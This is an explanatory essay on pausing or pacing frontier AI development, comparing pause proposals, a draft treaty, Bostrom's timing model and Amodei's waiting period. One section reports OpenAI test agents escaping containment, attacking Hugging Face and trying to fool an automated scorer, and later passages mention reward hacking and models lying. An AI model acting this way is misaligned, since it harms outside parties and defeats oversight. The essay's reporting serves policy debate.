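# Pausing frontier AI or continuing under rules: the arguments about regulatory capture and concentrated power

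## Frontier AI, the firms that lead it and the dispute over speed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do most of that work. Since 2023, and much more loudly since the summer of 2026, researchers, executives and politicians have argued over whether these companies should stop, slow down, or continue at speed under binding rules. Part of the argument is about power. Supporters of a halt say that continuing gives a few firms control of a powerful technology. Opponents reply that a halt or a slowdown would protect those same firms from competitors, and some suspect that the firms have begun to ask for one for this reason.

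### How a frontier model comes about

Training and running AI models takes computing power, known as compute. This requires electricity and data centres full of specialised chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia. Developers train a model in stages, using enormous quantities of data, chiefly text and computer code. At first the model only predicts the next fragment of a text, while an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to improve the predictions. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A model can also score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking played a large part in the events of July 2026.

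Before releasing a model, developers test it, partly to learn how much damage it could do, and add safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then sell access to their best models but keep the parameters private. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter the models. Release matters less than it may seem, because a firm can use a model internally long before selling it, or without ever selling it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in July 2026.

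These steps are publicly known in outline, but most organisations lack the money to carry them out. Leading firms seldom publish the cost of a single training run, but their fundraising indicates the scale. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, put the top technology firms' spending on AI infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars. Such sums pay for serving customers as well as for training, so they overstate the cost of building one model, but a firm needs more than one model to stay at the frontier. Most progress, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), comes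 from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and a lab's resources determine how many such experiments it can run at once. A newcomer that could afford one good training run would still lack what the leaders learned from many failed ones.

As of December 2026, the leading firms are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini. In *AI #197*, a survey of the week's AI news, Zvi (2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and assumes that American firms hold a large lead in capability. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese developers also train large models. The Chinese developers' open-weight models were closing the gap in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. People disagree about how long the American lead would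 survive an American slowdown.

### AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, but people use the phrase in two senses. In its June essay, Anthropic reserved it for the endpoint, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and wrote that it had not reached that point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also applies the phrase to the gradual process. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry (Amodei, 2026). People who disagree about whether it has begun may therefore be describing the same facts.

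The process has gone furthest in programming. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding tool Claude Code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median guess was that they produced around four times as much as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

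Research is harder to hand over to AI because it includes deciding which experiments are worth running. In one project, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents (copies of the model that work on their own for long periods) to tackle the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

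Anthropic also tested judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and its best model of April 2026 proposed a better next step in 64% of them. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. All these numbers come from the company that sells Claude, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions. Outside measurements also show the models becoming more capable. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a human. For Anthropic's models, that length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later.

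People worry that checking does not speed up along with building. Anthropic finds that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. The company expects that if AI systems took over the research too, compute would set the pace of progress, whereas today the supply of good researchers still matters. That would affect power as well as safety, because the firm with the best model and the most chips would also be best placed to build the next model.

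### The Hugging Face incident and the main dates

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents found ways to message one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated only the week of 7 to 13 July. They counted 1,200 agents exchanging messages and 700 taking part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By then the agents could already produce the answers to their test, and they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass off those answers as honest. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never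 made the check they hoped to beat. The harm was modest. The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. The episode caused alarm because no human had directed the attack, and because OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and delayed training runs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of acceleration, began to say that the industry might have to pace itself. One can object that the models were running with weaker safeguards than models on public sale have. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee containment of such tests, and Amodei pointed to similar, milder incidents at other firms,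 including his own. He fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, though the incident itself cannot confirm that forecast.

The dispute over speed is older than the incident, but most of its dates fall after it.

- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.
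- In October 2025 the same institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
- On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported, asked the US government to help develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in the wording given by MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).
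- In September 2026 Amodei's first essay proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits that companies in democracies would agree on, then coordination with authoritarian states.
- On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits.
- On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined principles for legislation and announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, a wait that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

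### How fast, and in whose hands

The dispute is about both speed and control. People disagree about whether frontier development should stop, slow or carry on, and about who should make that decision and who should hold the resulting systems. Whether someone is cautious or enthusiastic about AI does not reliably show whether they trust the companies.

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, quotes Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) and agrees with it entirely. He thinks a handful of unencumbered firms racing for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he does not want Amodei to set the pace, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei's competitors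 Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed the September proposal, although Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work. A slowdown would require such agreement among rivals, but anyone who suspects a cartel would also expect to see it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees with Amodei about how fast to develop frontier AI. He compares its development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's first essay as proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, when in his view the driver needs to stop. After the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) raised that figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. His argument would be the same if a government controlled the development. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not get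 there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely.

Those who want to press ahead are also divided about control. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the White House accord as settling the matter, since the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wants the benefits of AI to spread faster but insists that the technology "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". He was talking about the spread of AI through the economy, not the pace of frontier training, and Microsoft profits from that spread. Sacks and Amodei are far apart on speed, but both welcomed the accord, which leaves the firms to police themselves. They disagreed about what should follow it. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and two months later he was asking for legislation.

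The pace of AI development can affect who ends up in control of it. Critics in Allyn (2026), *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, warn that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. Which company leads also affects the pace. Amodei concedes in his second essay that a careful company has the most influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

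## Pausing or banning frontier development

Proposals for a "pause" range from one that would stop a single kind of training run for six months to one that could hold the whole field where it is for decades. They differ in what they stop, whom they bind, what triggers them, how long they last and what ends them. A proposal that leaves some of these terms open can gather more signatures, because each supporter can interpret it as they prefer, but inspectors could not enforce it.

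### Five proposals and their terms

The best known proposal is still the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, is one sentence long. The institute lists about 134,000 signatories, who include five Nobel laureates according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) has a longer plan based on a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is an article-by-article draft of such a treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated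 pausing* (2023) proposes a halt that begins only when a model fails a test.

| Proposal | What stops | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, with a government moratorium if they do not act quickly | Nothing further: it starts at once | At least six months | The passing of the time, which labs should use to write shared safety protocols |
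| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Nothing further | No set end | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| PauseAI, October 2024 version | Training of general AI above 10²⁵ operations, above 10¹² parameters, or with abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's | All UN member states, though single countries should begin alone | Nothing further | No set end | Knowledge of how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control |
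| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Member states, which would also act against projects elsewhere | The treaty's entry into force | Possibly decades | Conditions still open to debate, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems |
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Work on the failed model and similar ones | Participating frontier developers, or all of them by law | A model's failure in tests for dangerous capabilities | As long as the repair takes | Agreed safety thresholds |

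Only the 2023 letter and coordinated pausing are pauses in the strict sense. The other three are bans, because they have no set end and impose a demanding condition for lifting them. PauseAI's campaigners call their halt temporary, but they say aligning AI with human aims may be impossible, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, declined to sign the 2023 letter, writing in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little.

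PauseAI also changed its wording in February 2025, replacing the reference to GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025). In 2026 it described its demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty. The new wording will not date as quickly as a comparison with a 2023 model, but a regulator would still need a numerical threshold.

The superintelligence statement has a larger gap, because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence. A government that wanted to prevent one would have to ban AI development well short of it. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as a description of how the prohibition could work in practice.

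### How the draft treaty would work

The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computation instead. Member states would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations, require permission between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow training without oversight below 10²². Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³. Some models that existed in 2025 exceed the main ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

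A ceiling on training would have little effect if developers could hide their chips, so intelligence agencies and police in the member states would search for existing chips using supply-chain records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Anyone who owned more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals.

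The chip limit helps enforce the training ceiling, because sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and would need two years to reach 10²⁴. But they would pass 10²² in about a week, so a cheat could finish a run large enough to require permission on chips that no inspector watches.

For a declared run of that size, the government concerned would report the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest forbidden research. The technical body could halt the run midway if the model showed worrying abilities. An Executive Council would sit above the technical body, and its first members would be the United States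 and China, each with a veto.

The ban on research is the most unusual part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They base the ban on an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to less than one chip within three years to give the same protection, and eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers. The treaty would therefore forbid research that makes general models more capable or undermines verification, with exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor the forbidden research through interviews, informants and intelligence, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it.

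Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips and no machines for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The drafters admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and they propose a staged version that starts with transparency measures.

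### Pausing when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed a five-step scheme under which development would halt rarely and for a specific reason.

1. Developers or outside examiners test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
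3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

During the halt, developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released. They cannot do this for open-weight models, so participants would have to keep their frontier models' parameters private.

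The scheme has four versions. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor and let it pass on the warning, or be required by law to pause. An agreement among competitors to stop work may violate antitrust law, and Alaga and Schuett think an intermediary between the companies could ease that problem.

The proposal does not define how bad a result must be to count as a failure or which models count as similar. In a survey of 51 experts that it cites, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which is easy to agree to when "sufficiently" is undefined. The Hugging Face incident shows how much depends on the definitions. OpenAI delayed training runs afterwards, much as the second step requires. Under the full scheme, Anthropic and Google would also have had to stop work on similar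 models, and they could have argued for weeks about whether Claude or Gemini resembles an unreleased OpenAI model.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), written with PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma, rejects failed tests as the trigger for a pause because testers find only the dangers they think to look for. It prefers a limit on compute, which takes effect before a model exists, and would use tests only to adjust that limit as algorithms improve. The compute limit will stop some harmless models, whereas Alaga and Schuett's test-based trigger will miss some dangerous ones. Which error seems worse depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

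### A serious chance of irreversible harm

The case for a halt depends on four premises all being true: advanced AI carries a serious chance of irreversible harm, safety work advances more slowly than capabilities, people could use extra time to close that gap, and a halt can last long enough.

The evidence on the chance of harm is mostly expert opinion. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Nobody has a record of forecasting such events, so these figures show little more than how worried informed people are. The MIRI team argues that even a 10% chance would be intolerable, since regulators in other fields, such as the nuclear industry,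 take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about the risk, grants in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the risk may be high but disputes what follows from it. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and he compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation when refusing it is also dangerous.

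His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch lowered everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result leans heavily on the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

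In a more realistic model, people can delay the launch while safety work reduces the risk that it kills everyone. About one person in forty dies each year in the meantime, so waiting saves lives overall only while a year of safety work prevents more expected deaths than occur from ordinary causes that year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best delay is 8.1 months, according to Bostrom's tables. The risk is then still about 19%, and waiting another year would prevent roughly as many expected deaths as it would add. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is again about 19%.

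Many readers will take that last figure as a reason to reject the model. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who wants development to stop, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now, and he warns that a complete judgement would have to consider other factors. Anyone who gives future people much weight will see extinction as a far greater loss and will wait longer. Averages also make the gamble look more attractive than most people would find it, since few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. When Bostrom adds that reluctance to a version of the model that also discounts the future and assumes a better life afterwards, the delay grows from 8.1 months to 1.1 years. His argument still weakens the case for a ban somewhat. A serious chance of catastrophe justifies a delay only to the extent that the delay reduces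 that chance, so the case for a ban depends heavily on its other premises.

### Safety work that lags behind

Supporters of a halt point to known faults that developers have failed to remove. Scher and colleagues note that users can still jailbreak frontier models, or trick them into giving forbidden answers, and that models exploit flaws in their tests and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Supporters argue that if companies cannot solve these easier problems, they will not be ready for a system more intelligent than its overseers.

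In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose denies that safety is lagging. She argues that jailbreaks don't show a model is misaligned, because a model can be aligned with its users and still be tricked, just as a swindler can manipulate a person with good intentions. She also thinks AI is easier to shape than a child or a pet. Developers can inspect every parameter of a neural network, and training adjusts all of them towards whatever behaviour scores well, whereas nobody can read and rewire a brain.

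She thinks a pause would damage safety research. Researchers learn by trying an idea on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Before 2020 they had no general system to experiment on, and she believes the theories they produced then did little good and may have done harm.

Belrose's distinction between good intentions and resistance to trickery was a fair reply to the evidence of 2023, but it does not explain the behaviour of the July 2026 agents, because nobody had tricked them. Their behaviour also exposes a weakness in her argument about training. Adjusting every parameter towards a high score makes a model safe only if the score measures what the developers want, and those agents were looking for ways to fool a scorer. Her argument that researchers need capable models to study is stronger. But a halt today would leave them with far better models to study than GPT-4, so this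 objection now applies mainly to halts that last many years.

### What to do with the time

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently on their own and were capable of little deception or cheating. He compares working on their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and use to test remedies. He now believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, though he would gain them by limiting the speed of progress rather than halting training.

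Much of the 2023 letter's plan for the pause concerned institutions. Labs and independent experts would write common safety protocols, and governments would speed up work on new regulators, the tracking of large computing centres and rules on liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that all this would take longer than six months and presented the pause as a way to build political will. Amodei's comparison with bacteria does not apply to this part of the plan, because legislators do not need a more capable model to write a liability law.

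His reasoning can also be used against a halt now. If the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, those of 2026 may be too weak to teach them about later models. Bostrom similarly expects safety work to go fastest after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all mental tasks, but before they deploy it, because they can then examine the AGI itself. In one scenario in his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% a year for the next twelve, and slowly after that. If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. He therefore recommends moving quickly until AGI exists and pausing just before its release.

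The MIRI team would stop much earlier than Bostrom. It thinks an AGI that can automate AI research might already be beyond control, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. Bostrom and the team disagree mainly about whether developers can contain a finished system while they study it. OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July 2026 is some evidence against waiting until the last moment. Those agents ran with weakened safeguards, so a determined developer might do better, but Bostrom's plan depends on developers doing much better with a much more capable system.

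### Whether a halt can hold

Governments can stop a particular product quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company disabled them for every user. Muhammad Amir, who studies international security at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) that the order did not remove the danger, because Anthropic noted that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems.

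Amir doubts that the great powers would accept a wider halt, because neither the United States nor China would stop without proof that the other had stopped too. He argues that AI is harder to inspect than a nuclear programme, where inspectors can visit the centrifuges, because it depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent from all over the economy. American export controls also failed to stop China from making advanced chips. Within a year of the controls being tightened, the chipmaker SMIC was producing chips for Huawei that they were meant to prevent.

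The treaty's drafters have a partial answer. Their inspectors would look at chips, since a frontier model requires thousands of specialised ones and a site that holds them is hard to hide. Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and build limits on computation into the chips, although they acknowledge that such hardware is not ready. Algorithms are harder to police because a new method fits on a laptop, so for those the treaty depends on informants and spies.

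The proposal's own precedents also count against it to some degree. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues mention these failures and insist that nobody may build a superintelligence even once, which is a stricter result than the nuclear treaty has achieved.

Belrose expects the agreement governments actually produce to have many more gaps than the ideal treaty. Countries outside it would continue frontier development. In participating countries, illegal labs would rent hardware abroad, and legal ones would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by using fewer parameters more efficiently. Enforcement would become harder each year as hardware grew cheaper. She fears that a world authority strong enough to prevent all this might turn into a permanent tyranny.

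She also warns of an overhang, meaning unused hardware or methods that build up during a halt and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that the same money could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, better hardware alone would make AI systems 16 times faster after a ten-year halt and 256 times faster after a twenty-year halt. If governments then lifted the restrictions all at once, developers could train far more capable models almost immediately. In *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander summarises the worry that such a halt would replace gradual progress with sudden progress, leaving people less chance to debug simpler systems before they meet powerful ones.

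By the same arithmetic, the overhang from a short pause looks small. Six months would add about 15%, not counting the extra chips that companies would buy in the meantime. The overhang from a long halt depends heavily on what else stops. The 2023 letter placed no limit on chip development. PauseAI suggests considering limits on chip design and on the publication of more efficient algorithms. The MIRI treaty's ban on research would slow the build-up of new methods, and one condition for restarting might be a single, globally monitored project, so that private firms could not all race ahead on the accumulated hardware. Belrose replies that politicians are unlikely to manage a careful phase-out. Her objection is therefore strongest against a long halt that does not limit hardware. A stricter halt would address it, but governments would find that harder to agree on.

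### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have paused promising research before. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they better understood the hazards. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining their DNA to that of tumour viruses. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules under which most of the work could resume, while a few of the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year. The Future of Life Institute cites the episode as its precedent for pausing AI development and says it led to huge progress in biotechnology.

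As far as anyone knows, laboratories respected the moratorium, although no treaty, inspector or penalty compelled them. Berg's letter was clear about what should stop, and researchers could see what would end the halt. The case is good evidence that competing researchers can keep to a short, narrow, voluntary pause. It offers very little support for a ban that lasts decades, because researchers had to hold back for only about seven months.

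The biologists' moratorium has weaknesses even as a model for a short pause. The biologists risked losing a discovery to a competitor, but hardly any industry depended on their work yet. Genentech, the first company to build its business on the technique, was founded in 1976. The leading AI firms, by contrast, depend on investors who expect a return. The people who called for the moratorium also ran the experiments, but the AI employees who petitioned the US government in July 2026 do not decide which models their companies train. Governments also funded much of the biology and could attach conditions to the money.

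A pause on frontier AI training would be easier to monitor than the Asilomar moratorium on gene splicing. A researcher with a laboratory bench and modest equipment could have spliced genes unnoticed, but a frontier training run could hardly be hidden. However, the biologists had workable precautions within reach, including sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They could agree on when to resume because they knew roughly what safe work would look like. AI developers have not agreed on anything comparable, so no one would know what would justify lifting a similar moratorium on AI.

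## Pacing: legal limits on the speed of improvement

Pacing lets frontier AI development continue but limits how fast capabilities may grow. Because development never stops, nobody has to decide when it may restart, as they would after a pause. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

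Sources disagree on whether pacing includes a pause. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear in a country or in the world. A temporary pause fits that definition and is one of the group's options. The policy writer Anton Leicht distinguishes pacing from pausing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). He thinks a pause would be a blunder because developers would later have to resume from a worse position. To him, pacing means being able to choose the speed, going slower when progress threatens to overwhelm institutions and faster when security and resilience are good.

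Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation, and a person can consistently support either without the other. A law could slow progress just to give legislators and the people who defend computer systems time to react, without requiring any particular safeguard. It could also require strict safeguards without limiting speed.

### From an option to a number

The leading firms gradually took up the idea of pacing. Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, argued that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes this passage and adds that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. SiliconANGLE (2026), which attributes the essay to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported it as a call for a global agreement to pause or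 at least slow development, but the quoted sentence argues only for having the option.

According to Scientific American, Anthropic called the means of slowing down "a global coordination mechanism" but gave few details. It loosely modeled the mechanism on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company said the mechanism would succeed only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

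Employees of the leading firms took up the idea on 28 July in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,386. The many senior signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter.

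The letter calls for an international effort to build the tools. Because it does not call on anyone to slow down now, and sets no speed, law or date for using the tools, people with quite different views could sign it. In the personal comments below the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wants coordination to slow the race, while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, says labs should begin designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Sutskever warns that pacing will work only internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse.

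In his September essay, Amodei turned the request into a three-step plan, though he said companies and governments need not take the steps strictly in order. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination among companies in democracies is legally difficult and would need government support. Any agreement with authoritarian governments would depend on whether anyone could verify their compliance. He expected that even a paced frontier would still seem to move fast.

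The November essay gave a figure for how fast is too fast, which the September plan had not done. It outlines five principles for a federal law. The first three concern risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and the fourth is a speed limit on self-improvement. The fifth, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

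### The waiting period

Amodei's speed limit is a rule about what a company may do with a new model inside its own walls. It would work like this:

1. A company finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones.
2. A waiting period begins, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially.
3. During that time the company may not use the new model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. The rule does not forbid it to continue that research with older models.
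4. When the period ends, the new model may join the research. The next significantly better model then has to wait in its turn.

Amodei chose a delay because he sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum and needed a principled place to draw a line. At one end are mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data, for which AI companies have used models for years. A ban on all use of models in AI development would forbid these. At the other end is self-improvement with no human involvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. A waiting period allows the mundane uses after a delay and puts a gap of known length between generations of models.

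Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days and applies to each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. The company describes it as an experiment and a small first step. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Amodei called that delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

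### What a wait does to ten generations

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule would act. Suppose the first new model takes 4 months to build, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before because better models speed up the research. With no waiting period, ten generations take

4 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹) ≈ 18 months.

Suppose also, for now, that all research stops during each wait. Ten waits of 14 days add about 4.6 months, and ten waits of 60 days add almost 20.

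| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 122 days | 136 days | 182 days |
| Fifth | 50 days | 64 days | 110 days |
| Tenth | 16 days | 30 days | 76 days |
| All ten | about 18 months | about 22 months | about 38 months |

The wait matters more as the cycles get shorter. In this example, a 60-day wait lengthens the first cycle by half but makes the tenth more than four times as long. Without a wait, the cycles shrink so quickly that even an endless series of generations would fit into 20 months. With it, a company could never complete more than about six cycles a year. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if progress runs away, which is when people would most want to slow it down. METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier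 suggests that cycles may already be shortening.

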